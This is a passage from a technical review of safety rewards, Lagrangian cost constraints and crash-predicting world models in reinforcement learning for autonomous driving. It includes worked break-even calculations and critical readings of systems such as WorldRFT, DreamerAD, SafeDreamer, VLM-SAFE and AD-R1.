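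With a multiplying gate, all four crashes instead score exactly 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) examined how often this matters in 300 scenes edited to put a hazard in the car's path. It sampled groups of paths for these scenes from ReCogDrive, a driving policy built on a vision-language model, taken after its imitation training. It then counted the groups in which the scores differed at all, and those in which at least one safe path scored above the average. It concluded that the policy explores too little for the method to work, and that simply adding the dangerous scenes to the training data would probably not teach it to react.

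Adding dangerous scenes, whether edited or imagined, helps only if the policy occasionally tries the right response. A policy that never brakes hard in its samples cannot learn from GRPO that braking hard is good. Larger sample groups help somewhat, and a developer can also insert a braking path by hand.

*ExploreVLA* (Sheng, 2026) adds an exploration reward to the PDM score, along with a safety threshold, and reports consistent gains over the PDM score alone. It also shows three scenes in which the trained policy corrected a dangerous mistake, one of which was running a stop sign. Three selected scenes are weak evidence, and the safety part of the reward is hard to credit with the stop-sign correction because the original PDM score has no term for stop signs.

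Groups in which no candidate crashes can be equally uninformative. WorldRFT's reward is either −1 or 0, so all safe paths score the same, and the policy learns only from scenes in which some candidates crash and others do not.

### How the size of the penalty can disappear

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across scenes, but it also magnifies small differences within a scene. In a group of safe paths with scores between 0.91 and 0.94, a trivial difference in comfort affects the update as much as a crash does in another scene.

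Normalizing rewards within a group can also cancel out the size of the penalty that the designer chose. If seven of eight paths score 0 and the eighth crashes and scores −P, the average is −P/8 and the standard deviation is P × √7 ÷ 8. The crashing path's advantage is therefore −√7, or about −2.6, whether P is 40 or 40,000.

*Plan-R1* (2025) argues that standard GRPO gives too little weight to rare but critical safety violations because of this division. Its version keeps the absolute size of the rewards and reports better safety on the nuPlan benchmark, particularly in tests where the traffic reacts. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* also leaves out the division and reports more robust learning. A designer who wants the size of the penalty to affect the trained policy should do the same, or at least check that raising the penalty changes the policy.

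### What DreamerAD and WorldRFT achieved

The table separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other improvements. DreamerAD builds on Epona, an existing world model that also plans paths.

| System and test | Earlier system | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldRFT, nuScenes collision rate | 0.30% (LAW) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| WorldRFT, NAVSIM PDM score | 84.6 (LAW) | 87.0 | 87.8 |
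| DreamerAD, NAVSIM extended score | 85.1 (Epona) | same | 87.7 |
| DreamerAD, NAVSIM PDM score | 86.2 (Epona) | same | 88.7 |

WorldRFT presents the fall in collision rate from 0.30% to 0.05% as its main safety result, but more than half of that fall came from a better network design, before any reinforcement learning. The nuScenes test is also open-loop. The policy proposes a three-second path from a recorded moment, and a program checks that path against the recorded traffic. The car then continues along the human driver's route, so the policy never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

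These rates reflect very few collisions. The usual nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so 0.15% is about nine frames and 0.05% is about three. The rates are also averages over one, two and three seconds. After reinforcement learning, no collisions remained within the first two seconds, but the rate at three seconds fell only from 0.23% to 0.16%. In WorldRFT's comparison of group sizes, the rate was 0.08% for groups of 5, 0.05% for groups of 10 and 0.07% for groups of 15. Those differences amount to one or two frames, which is too few to justify choosing one group size over another.

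A version that used the same safety loss in ordinary supervised training had a collision rate of 0.10%, so part of the benefit came from penalising collisions and part from trying different paths. The difference is again only about three frames.

On NAVSIM, reinforcement learning raised WorldRFT's collision score from 97.5 to 97.8 and its drivable-area score from 96.0 to 96.8. Its time-to-collision score stayed at 94.0, which is consistent with a reward that penalises contact but not near misses.

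WorldRFT is also weaker evidence for training on imagined crashes than its name suggests, because the method as described does not need an imagined future to detect a collision. Its world model helps the policy learn a useful latent state, but the reward compares the candidate path with the outlines of nearby road users. The outlines apparently come from the dataset's labels, since the policy has no object detector.

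DreamerAD takes its reward from imagined futures. On the extended score, it did better than Epona on collisions (98.0 versus 97.1), drivable area (97.2 versus 95.7) and time to collision (97.4 versus 96.3). It did worse on progress (87.8 versus 88.6), which Yang and colleagues describe as a deliberate trade for safety. A collision score of 98.0 still means an at-fault collision in at least 2% of the scenes.

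DreamerAD's extended score fell to 86.4 without the faster world model and to 87.0 without the step-by-step reward. It fell to 86.6 when WorldRFT's random variation replaced DreamerAD's way of choosing candidates, which keeps them close to human paths. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to jerky paths that make the world model hallucinate. Training the reward model on a fifth of the data lowered the score only to 87.5. None of these tests compares the logarithmic reward with a weighted sum, so they offer no evidence that the logarithm itself makes driving safer.

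DreamerAD's reward model also learned from the scoring rules that produce the test result, while Epona learned by imitation, without those rules. Part of the 2.6-point gain may therefore come from learning what the benchmark measures, which is useful only as far as the benchmark reflects safe driving. NAVSIM's recorded traffic does not react to either policy. Yan and colleagues had already reported a PDM score of 91.9, so Yang and colleagues are wrong to claim that 88.7 is the best of any method based on a world model.

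### A left turn and the price of a collision

A car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic. It can take a tight gap now or wait 6 seconds for a wide one. Taking the tight gap ends in a collision once in 10,000 attempts, and waiting is safe. The reward subtracts one point for every second of delay and P points for a collision.

Going now saves 6 points but adds an expected collision penalty of P ÷ 10,000. The two are equal at P = 60,000. By choosing P, the designer in effect equates a collision with P seconds of delay, and the break-even value is about 17 hours. The best policy always takes the gap when P is below 60,000 and always waits when P is above it, so raising P from 59,000 to 61,000 completely reverses the behaviour. At exactly 60,000, going, waiting and any mixture of the two are equally good.

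Gaps in real traffic vary, so the policy takes only those where the collision risk is smaller than the seconds saved divided by the collision penalty P. By choosing P, the designer sets how much risk the policy accepts per second saved, but the number of collisions also depends on how often tight gaps occur. If the world model underestimates the risk tenfold, the break-even penalty rises tenfold, to 600,000.

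Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight paths, four that go and four that wait, and each imagined rollout either contains a crash or does not. In about 9,996 groups out of 10,000, no path crashes and every path that goes has an advantage of +1. In the other four groups, the crashing path's advantage can be no lower than about −2.6, for the reason given above. On average, the updates therefore push the policy strongly towards going, and no penalty is large enough to reverse this. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the break-even point would return to exactly 60,000.

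The designer can also avoid the problem by scoring each path with its predicted probability of a collision. Each path in which the car goes then has a reward of 6 − P ÷ 10,000, where P is the collision penalty, so the reward is negative for any penalty above 60,000. For this to work, the network must distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, which is hard to learn from a few hundred paths per scene.

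### The risk that a reward accepts

The same break-even calculation works for an entire reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied it to published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 in detail. Nine of those 10 gave enough information for the calculation.

In the first comparison, which should be easy, seven of the nine reward functions scored a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination higher than one that never leaves its parking space.

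For a reward that passes this test, Knox and colleagues calculate how reliable a driver has to be before driving scores better than staying parked. The break-even probability p of a successful trip satisfies:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash halfway)

They then convert p into a distance:

km per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The 0.5 is there because the trip that ends in a crash covers half the route.

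Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States crashes. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to road standards. The human figures also cover only police-reported collisions, which leaves out many minor ones, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

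If a reward pays one point per metre and nothing for standing still, driving scores better than standing still only when the average distance between crashes, in metres, exceeds the crash penalty. With MetaDrive's 40-point penalty, the break-even rate is roughly one crash every 40 metres if distance is counted in metres, and the bonuses for speed and finishing make it slightly more lenient. A break-even rate of one collision per 500,000 km would require a penalty of 500 million points.

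The PDM score ranks a parked car (0.58) above a crash (0). But a policy that drove perfectly in 60% of scenes and crashed in the other 40% would score 0.60, more than the parked car. If each scene covers 40 metres, the formula gives a break-even point of one collision every 76 metres. NAVSIM introduced the score to compare planners over four seconds, and many scenes have a path that is both fast and safe. The small penalty for a crash matters in scenes where the safe option is slow, such as the left turn.

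Knox and colleagues address the objection that a beginner facing a realistic crash penalty would learn not to move, because it crashes constantly. They reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. They argue that the true reward describes the task and should not depend on the learner's current skill.

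Later systems have adopted the first of these suggestions. AD-R1, DreamerAD and WorldRFT all start from a policy trained by imitation, so they do not need a low penalty to get an untrained policy moving. However, none of them derives its weights from a collision rate that would be acceptable on the road.

The review also found problems that no penalty can fix. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward encouraged behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of measuring only results. The MetaDrive reward does this too. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping such hints separate from the true reward and using methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged. All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning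 method and one set of roads but have unknown effects with others.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money instead. Governments put a value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. Suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour and one collision in 1,000 at this left turn is fatal. The break-even penalty of 60,000 seconds is then worth about $330, but deaths alone cost an average of $11,600 per collision, or about 2.1 million seconds. With the larger penalty, the policy waits, and would take the tight gap only if the risk of a collision were below about 1 in 350,000.

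## Encoding safety as a constraint

A safety constraint lets the designer set an acceptable collision rate, rather than choose a penalty for collisions, as with a safety reward, and find out later how often the car crashes. Training then adjusts the penalty to try to meet that rate. A collision rate is easier to compare with human driving than a penalty is, but it is only an average, and a policy can finish training without meeting the limit.

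### From a budget to a price

A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it, the cost budget. If R(π) is the expected total reward of a drive under policy π, C(π) the expected total cost and d the budget, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

If every collision has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, C(π) is the expected number of collisions per drive. Running a red light or crossing a road edge can have its own cost and budget.

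This reading works only if late costs count in full. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) adds up the costs of a drive without discounting. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights each step slightly less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.997, a collision at step 500 counts as only 0.22 of a collision, so a policy could meet the budget by crashing later.

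Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so developers fold the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose we pick the λ that minimizes L for each policy. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit. If it is under budget, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. Choosing the policy with the highest L therefore solves the original problem of maximizing reward within the budget.

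Training alternates between two updates. For a fixed λ, the term λ × d is a constant, so maximising L means maximising R(π) − λ × C(π). This is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ per collision. The program then adjusts the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while the policy is under it. Training has settled when the policy is optimal for the current multiplier and the multiplier has stopped changing. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same method to limit an underwater robot's power consumption, and describes the multiplier as a state of the optimiser that replaces a hand-picked weight. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning for cars, calls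 this Lagrangian approach the most common one in constrained reinforcement learning.

### A budget for the left turn

In the left-turn example, the tight gap saves 6 seconds and ends in a collision once in 10,000 attempts. If the designer allows 1 collision in 100,000 turns, the car can take the tight gap in 10% of turns, which saves an average of 0.6 seconds per turn.

No fixed penalty singles out the policy of going 10% of the time. Below 60,000 points, the best policy is to always go, which causes ten times as many crashes as the budget allows. Above 60,000, the best policy is to always wait, which leaves the budget unused. At exactly 60,000, going 10% of the time scores the same as going 90% of the time.

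A multiplier instead moves up and down around 60,000. Below that value, the policy goes, its collision rate is 9 in 100,000 over budget, and the multiplier rises. Above it, the policy waits, its collision rate is 1 in 100,000 under budget, and the multiplier falls. The multiplier rises nine times as fast as it falls, so the policy goes for a tenth of its updates and waits for the rest, and its average collision rate over training equals the budget.

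The developer has to release one policy, though, and a snapshot saved at the wrong point in training always takes the gap. One solution is to choose at random between saved snapshots for each turn. Another is a policy that randomly takes the gap 10% of the time, but the released version must keep that randomness. Developers often test a policy by always using its most likely action. A policy that takes the gap 10% of the time would then never take it, and one that takes it 60% of the time would always take it.

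Real gaps vary in size, so the jump is less abrupt. A slightly higher penalty makes the policy reject slightly more of them, so some fixed penalty would meet the budget almost exactly. With the multiplier, nobody has to search for that penalty, or search again when the traffic or the rest of the reward changes.

Rare collisions also make the Lagrange multiplier noisy. If each update counts collisions in 1,000 imagined turns, a policy that always goes has no collisions in about 90% of updates. The multiplier drops a little in each of those updates, and then a single collision raises it by 99 times the size of one drop. The average change is correct, but either the step size η has to be small or the update has to use predicted collision probabilities instead of counts.

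Developers who train with GRPO also have to leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it cancels the multiplier just as it cancels a fixed penalty. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a study of language-model agents, combines multipliers with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this step.

### SafeDreamer's training loop

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a multiplier to DreamerV3, a general-purpose method for training policies inside a world model. Earlier systems such as LAMBDA had already combined the two ideas, but SafeDreamer got much closer to zero cost and became a reference point for later work on driving. Its main version works as follows, where "real" cost means cost that the simulator recorded during an actual drive:

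1. The program draws stored sequences of 16 steps and trains the world model to predict observations, rewards and costs. The cost head learns from real cost.
2. Starting from recorded moments, the policy acts for 15 imagined steps, and the heads predict a reward and a cost for each.
3. The reward critic learns from imagined reward, and a separate cost critic learns from imagined cost.
4. The policy update increases imagined reward and reduces imagined cost, weighted by the multiplier.
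5. The multiplier update compares imagined cost with the budget and moves the price up or down.
6. The policy drives one episode in the simulator. The program stores the new data, including the real cost, and returns to step 1.

The policy and the weight on the safety penalty both depend on the world model. If the model fails to predict crashes, the policy appears to stay within the safety limit and the weight falls.

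Another version, OSRP-Lag, updates the multiplier from the real cost of each episode, so a crash that the world model failed to predict still raises the multiplier. This helps only if the model predicts at least some risk, because multiplying a predicted cost of zero by a larger number still gives zero.

OSRP-Lag also plans while it drives. At each decision, it samples 500 action sequences, simulates 15 steps of each, and discards those whose predicted cost is too high. It ranks the rest by reward minus λ times cost, then samples again around the best ones. After six rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan. If too few sequences are safe enough, it ranks all of them by cost alone. Because this planning is slow, Huang and colleagues also developed the version above.

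The OSRP-Lag settings cap the multiplier at 0.1. A cap stops the multiplier from growing without limit, but once the multiplier reaches it, the constraint acts as a fixed penalty. In the left-turn example, any cap below 60,000 would let the policy take every tight gap.

Huang and colleagues usually set the budget at 2 per episode, because a cost head predicts small positive costs even in safe states, and a budget of zero could reject every plan. These small costs are a much bigger problem on the road, where the collision rates that matter are far lower. If the head predicts a cost of 0.001 per step on an empty street, the total over 15 steps is 0.015, which is 1,500 times the left-turn budget.

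### SafeDreamer's results

SafeDreamer's main result comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which small robots move around obstacles. On five camera-based tasks, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% lower safety cost. None of these tasks involves a road vehicle; the robot called "Car" has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely.

Huang and colleagues report three vehicle tests in an appendix:

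| Test | What adds to the cost | SafeDreamer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, road with traffic | Each step in a collision or off the road | Cost 2.2, reached the goal in 100% of drives | PPO with a shaped reward: cost 14.1, 72% |
| Car-Racing, seen from above | Each step in which a wheel skids | Cost 0.04, reward 763 | DreamerV3: cost 580, reward 775 |
| FormulaOne, racetrack | Hitting barriers or fences | Cost 0.43, reward 25.3 | DreamerV3: cost 56.4, reward 32.2 |

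Only MetaDrive has other traffic. The test there consisted of ten drives on the training road, with the vehicles in new positions. SafeDreamer learned to stop when traffic ahead was dense and continue when it cleared, but its cost of 2.2 means it still spent about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road.

These comparisons don't show whether a constraint works better than a penalty. PPO has a penalty but no world model, so either difference could explain the gap. DreamerV3 has a world model but optimises reward alone, and its reward gave it no incentive to avoid skidding. A fair test would give DreamerV3 a well-chosen penalty for the same events.

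The ablation experiments are more useful to a developer. When the world model no longer had to reconstruct the camera image, the cost stopped falling. Weighting violations more heavily when training the cost head seemed to lower the cost, probably because violations are so rare in the data.

### VLM-SAFE

SafeDreamer has to drive with a partly trained policy to collect data, whereas VLM-SAFE learns only from recorded drives. Qu and colleagues recorded these drives in CARLA, using policies already trained with DreamerV3. VLM-SAFE's policy receives a bird's-eye image that includes other vehicles' intentions, so it has information that a real car would lack. It chooses from 15 combinations of steering and acceleration.

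Qwen-VL-8B, a vision-language model, assigns the safety score α that the world model learns to predict. It is prompted to check whether anything blocks the view within 2 metres, then list the road users, before choosing a number. An empty highway scores 1, ordinary city traffic 0.7, a red light 0.3 and a pedestrian in the car's lane 0.2.

The scores fell as the simulator's own measure of risk rose, but they sometimes stayed high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues blame the model's limited ability to recognise accidents and how few crashes the data contained. Some of those crashes were rear-end collisions, which the front camera cannot show. Their correction caps the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost exceeds 0.9, so a crash can still score higher than a red light.

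Because the world model predicts α, the vision-language model does not have to run during policy training or driving. The policy learns to repeat recorded actions, with more weight on those that earned more reward than usual:

weight = (ε + (1 − ε) × α) × exp(β × reward advantage)

The reward advantage is how much better an action is than the average from the same state, and β sets its weight. The first bracket is the safety gate, and ε keeps it above zero. If ε is 0.1, a state with a safety score of 0.9 has a gate of 0.91, and one with a score of 0.2 has a gate of 0.28. Reward-seeking updates are about a third as strong in the second, riskier state.

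Qu and colleagues prove that the gate does not change which action gets the most weight, because it is the same for every action in a state. With a pedestrian in the lane, it weakens the training signal for braking as much as the signal for accelerating. The multiplier is meant to make the policy prefer the safer action, but in the published training loss it appears only in a term that depends on the state and not directly on the action. That term can change the policy only if training sends gradients back through the imagined rollout. A developer who re-implements the method should put the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage in the exponent, which matches the objective that Qu and colleagues start from.

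They compare VLM-SAFE with four other methods. FOSP (short for fine-tuning offline safe policy) also combines a world model with a safety constraint. It starts from a policy trained safely on stored data and improves it through the world model. DreamerV3 has no constraint, and the imitation policy copies the recorded drives. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns from stored data without a world model and deliberately gives low estimates to actions that the data does not contain. Each cell shows the average cost and the share of routes finished:

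| Task | VLM-SAFE | FOSP | DreamerV3 | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 18.8, 20% | 19.8, 10% | 22.2, 19% | 19.5, 19% | 24.4, 59% |
| Lane merge | 2.5, 26% | 2.6, 15% | 2.5, 10% | 3.7, 9% | 3.2, 8% |
| Left turn | 1.8, 52% | 1.9, 37% | 1.7, 51% | 2.0, 35% | 1.6, 51% |
| Navigation | 42.1, 1% | 45.7, 0% | 51.6, 0% | 39.4, 0% | 54.3, 0% |
| Right turn | 2.8, 19% | 2.6, 10% | 2.7, 20% | 2.2, 41% | 2.0, 60% |
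| Roundabout | 3.7, 8% | 4.6, 4% | 5.8, 10% | 4.8, 2% | 5.7, 8% |

The cost combines collisions, time to collision, closeness to other vehicles and leaving the lane, so it is not a count of crashes. VLM-SAFE has the lowest cost in three of the six tasks, but it fails to finish most routes in five of the six. On right turns, CQL finishes three times as many routes as VLM-SAFE at a lower cost.

The cost budget was 10. If it is in the same units as the table, every method exceeded it on the four-lane road and in navigation, and every method, including those without a constraint, met it in the other four tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the constraint works. Adding only the multiplier to DreamerV3 raised the average cost in three of the six tasks. On left turns it rose from 1.7 to 3.8, although the results varied widely. Then adding the safety score reduced the average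 cost in all six tasks, so the evidence is better for the score than for the multiplier.

With three times as many vehicles on the four-lane road, VLM-SAFE finished 15% of routes, down from 20%, and FOSP finished 8%, down from 10%.

Tetteh and Fleming tested a similar idea without a world model. They used CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare each frame with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. None of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision on a simulated racetrack, and feeding the danger score into the multiplier update had a negligible effect. Adding the safe-driving score to the reward reduced the share of drives with very high cost from 31.6% to 19.4% in MetaDrive's densest traffic, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the lightest. Part of the improvement may come from cars that barely moved, since 28.6% of drives in dense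 traffic had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Qwen-VL-8B is more capable than CLIP, but its scores were also least reliable around collisions.

### What an average budget allows

A fleet that makes a million of these left turns a day can have ten collisions a day within a budget of 1 in 100,000. The limit applies to the average, so it does not restrict where the collisions happen or who gets hurt. Suppose that 1% of the turns are at a junction with poor visibility, where taking the tight gap causes a collision once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always takes the gap there and never takes it anywhere else meets the budget exactly, but people at that junction face a hundred times the intended risk.

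Training may also fail to keep the average cost within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO with a multiplier and a budget of 25 per drive. In the densest traffic, 39.2% of the test drives exceeded 25, and 31.6% exceeded 100. Cost is never negative, so the average must have been at least 31.6, even though the test scenarios came from the training pool. The policy took its most likely actions in the test but random ones in training, which may explain some of the difference. A developer should therefore measure the collision rate of the exact policy that will drive.

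The multiplier can keep oscillating even when the problem does not require a mixture, because the policy responds to it with a delay. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still learning to drive carefully, so it overshoots and the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls until the crashes return. OSRP-Lag reduces this oscillation with PID control, a standard engineering method. It calculates the multiplier from the current excess over the budget, a running total of past excesses, and the latest rise in cost. The last term lets the multiplier respond to rising cost before the excess accumulates.

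SafeDreamer's published pseudocode for this step seems to contain a mistake. It adds the latest rise in cost, rather than the excess over the budget, to the running total. As written, the penalty weight would stay flat while the cost was steadily over budget, and the running total could never decrease.

Policies also exceed the budget while they learn, because the multiplier that penalizes violations starts near zero and rises only after they occur. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports collision counts from training in the traffic simulator SUMO. On a long mixed route, SAC, a standard method, had about 556 collisions in 2,000 training drives, compared with about 454 when a multiplier was added. At an unprotected left turn in dense traffic, the multiplier version had more collisions than plain SAC, 132 against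 110. After training, the multiplier version still crashed in 17% of test drives on the long route, compared with 24% for SAC. Hu and colleagues point out that violations become rarer as the policy improves, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

Crashes during training matter when a half-trained policy has to collect data on a real road, and a constraint is no protection there.

### Limits on the worst drives and on single situations

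Several methods replace the limit on average cost with a stricter one. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost of a drive exceeds some value, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of drives have a cost above 25. This would have been a useful addition to Tetteh and Fleming's test. A chance constraint makes no difference when the cost is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then already the probability of a collision.

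Tail-risk constraints limit the average cost of the worst drives, usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. CVaR adds little when the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If 1 drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, the worst 1% of drives include every crash and have an average cost of 0.001. This is 100 times the overall average, so limiting CVaR has the same effect as limiting the overall average.

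CVaR makes a difference when the cost includes severity. Suppose that in 100,000 turns, one policy has ten light bumps, each with a cost of 1, and another has one serious crash with a cost of 10. Their average costs are equal, but in the worst 1 in 100,000 turns, the first policy has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 10. A CVaR limit of 5 on that tail therefore allows the bumps and rules out the crash. The tail has to be about as rare as the crash, because over the worst 1% of turns the two policies have the same average cost again. Estimating CVaR for a tail as small as 1 in 100,000 requires a very large number of rollouts and a world model trained on enough serious crashes to predict them correctly.

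A per-state constraint applies the limit to every situation separately. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method called Feasible Actor-Critic, in which a network gives each state its own multiplier λ(s). With Q(s) for the expected future reward from state s under the policy and Q_c(s) for the expected future cost, the objective is the average over states of:

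Q(s) − λ(s) × (Q_c(s) − d)

At the junction with poor visibility, the penalty weight rises until the policy stops taking the tight gap. At a junction where turning is safe, the weight stays at zero, so the policy does not become needlessly slow. The policy can no longer meet the safety limit by averaging risk across the two junctions.

This method only works where a safe action exists. If a child steps out 3 metres in front of a moving car, there may be no action that brings the risk under the limit, and the penalty weight for that state keeps growing without improving the policy. The network may then assign high weights to similar but harmless scenes. The developer needs to handle such states separately, for example by minimising severity once a collision is unavoidable. The method also depends on the cost critic being accurate in each state, because errors cannot cancel out as they can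 in an average.

Some methods check whole plans or the next few steps. Liu and colleagues train a policy for motorway overtaking with an average budget, but at each decision their method also simulates several candidate plans and discards those whose total predicted cost is too high. Hu and colleagues apply the multiplier to the predicted risk a few steps ahead, a measure that combines the world model's predicted cost with its uncertainty. Their policy crashed in 5% of test drives on the long route and had about 284 collisions during training, far fewer than SAC with an ordinary multiplier.

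The constraint itself probably did not produce this improvement. The limit on the predicted risk was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted cost, which Hu and colleagues interpret as the probability of a violation, makes up 90% of that risk. A policy with an average violation probability of one in two could therefore satisfy the constraint, so the multiplier would usually fall towards zero. Their method also puts a large penalty on unsafe outcomes and uses a more elaborate world model, and none of their tests removes only the multiplier.

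### Choosing between a reward and a constraint

A constraint is the better choice for collisions when the designer can justify an acceptable rate and has enough rollouts to measure it. It is also convenient when several kinds of violation need separate limits, or when the rest of the reward is still changing, because the multipliers adjust automatically. If the acceptable rate is smaller than the cost head's errors, the multiplier responds mostly to those errors, and a fixed penalty is more predictable.

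A reward suits matters of degree, such as passing distance, hard braking or the severity of an unavoidable impact. Few designers could say how many near misses per 1,000 km are acceptable, but most would agree that fewer is better. Designers can also combine constraints and rewards, with a limit on collisions and small reward penalties for near misses.

Even with a constraint, the designer should check the penalty per collision that training arrives at. In the left-turn example it is about 60,000 seconds, which means that for every collision, 100,000 passengers save 0.6 seconds each, or 17 hours in total. In the earlier calculation, the deaths alone accounted for 2.1 million seconds per collision. By that standard, a collision budget of 1 in 100,000 is too high for this junction, and the car should wait.

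## Training the world model to predict crashes

A penalty or a cost budget works only on crashes that the world model predicts, and a model trained on ordinary driving predicts very few. Developers have tried to correct this by adding crashes to the training data. They edit safe recordings so that the car hits something, collect dashcam videos of real accidents, or drive recklessly in a simulator.

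### Why the obstacle disappears

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that even the dangerous moments in driving logs almost always end safely, because the driver brakes or steers in time. The model therefore learns what follows a dangerous moment almost entirely from those that ended well. This explains the optimistic bias that Yan and colleagues found.

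The model receives the planned path as an input, which probably makes the bias worse. In a recording, the car drives only where there is room, so its path is always clear when it arrives. A model can learn this as a rule, since it holds throughout the training data. If a policy then proposes a path through the parked van, a model that has learned the rule predicts empty road where the van is.

The Wisconsin researchers tested two existing video world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings in which the recording car was about to crash. Each model received one frame and the car's actual path, but nothing about how other road users would move. With half a second left before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 scenes and GEM in 12.

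The researchers also sorted the missed collisions by what prevented the crash in the imagined video. Most often, the imagined car left the path it had been given, for example by stopping early. In another common group, the gap never closed because the other vehicle matched the car's speed or the picture froze. These two groups account for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for both models. In the rest, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. An imagined car that brakes by itself is harder to spot as an error than a van that vanishes, because the braking looks like good driving.

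These models might be able to generate crashes but do so only rarely, since a video model starts from random noise and different noise produces a different future. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StressDream* by searching for noise that leads to a crash. They adjusted the noise in small steps to make a vision-language model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the video showed a collision, while keeping it statistically similar to ordinary random noise. The original Vista still produced no collisions. A version that they had fine-tuned on real collision videos did, and it matched the requested event better with random noise than the original did with the search. Sampling more futures from the original model would therefore not help, because it had not learned to generate crashes.

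### Turning safe recordings into crashes

For AD-R1, Yan and colleagues make their own crashes by editing recordings from nuScenes. They call the method counterfactual synthesis, and it has four steps:

1. A program uses the dataset's labels to separate the fixed surroundings, the other road users and the car.
2. It picks a target for the car to hit or drive onto. This can be a point just outside the road, a fixed object such as a barrier or building, or the place where a moving road user will be if it keeps its speed and direction.
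3. It generates a path that bends towards the target.
4. It recalculates the recorded future as it would look from that path.

The supplement by Yan and colleagues gives the path as a blend of two positions:

position at step k = (1 − γₖ) × position if the car carried on as before + γₖ × position on a straight line to the target

γₖ = (k ÷ K)²

The path has K = 6 steps, half a second apart. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the target is a cyclist waiting 42 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the car's course. The car has moved 11 centimetres to the right after one second, 89 centimetres after two, and the full 3 metres after three. Its sideways acceleration never exceeds about 2 m/s², so a real car could follow this path. Yan and colleagues chose the slow start to imitate a gradual drift or a loss of control. These paths don't cover sudden swerves by a policy.

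The fourth step is needed because each occupancy grid has the car at its centre, so everything else shifts when the car takes a different path. For every cube in the new grid, the program looks up the matching place in the recorded one:

new grid(cube) = recorded grid(T(cube))

Here T converts a position relative to the car on its new path into a position relative to the car in the recording. In the example, the cyclist and the car on the new path both end up 3 metres to the right of the recorded car, so in the new grid the cyclist's cubes lie inside the car.

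In these edited futures, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, and the car passes through them. The main paper credits the method with "high physical fidelity", while the supplement more fairly calls the synthetic physics "simplified approximations". The examples are good enough for AD-R1's collision penalty, which measures only overlap. But they contain no information about what follows a first impact, such as a car being pushed into the next lane. They may also teach the model that other drivers never brake to avoid a crash, which would make it predict collisions that a real driver would prevent.

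The finished set contains 1,800 synthetic clips. Of these, 40% show collisions with moving road users, 30% show collisions with fixed objects, and 30% show vehicles driving off the road. During training, 20% of the samples come from this set and 80% from ordinary nuScenes driving. Because the synthetic set is small, its clips repeat often.

### Keeping the imagined car on its path

AD-R1 also changes the model itself so that its predictions depend more on the planned path. A gating module draws the path as a mask on a map of the scene. A small network turns the mask into a number between 0 and 1 for each location, and the model multiplies its internal features by these numbers. This is meant to stop the model from ignoring an obstacle on the path. The multiplication can only weaken features, so a designer who copies the module should check that the model still detects vehicles approaching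 from the side.

The other change is a fidelity loss, which penalises the model when the imagined car leaves the path it was given:

fidelity loss = sum over the future steps of weight × (distance between the predicted centre of the car and its position on the planned path)²

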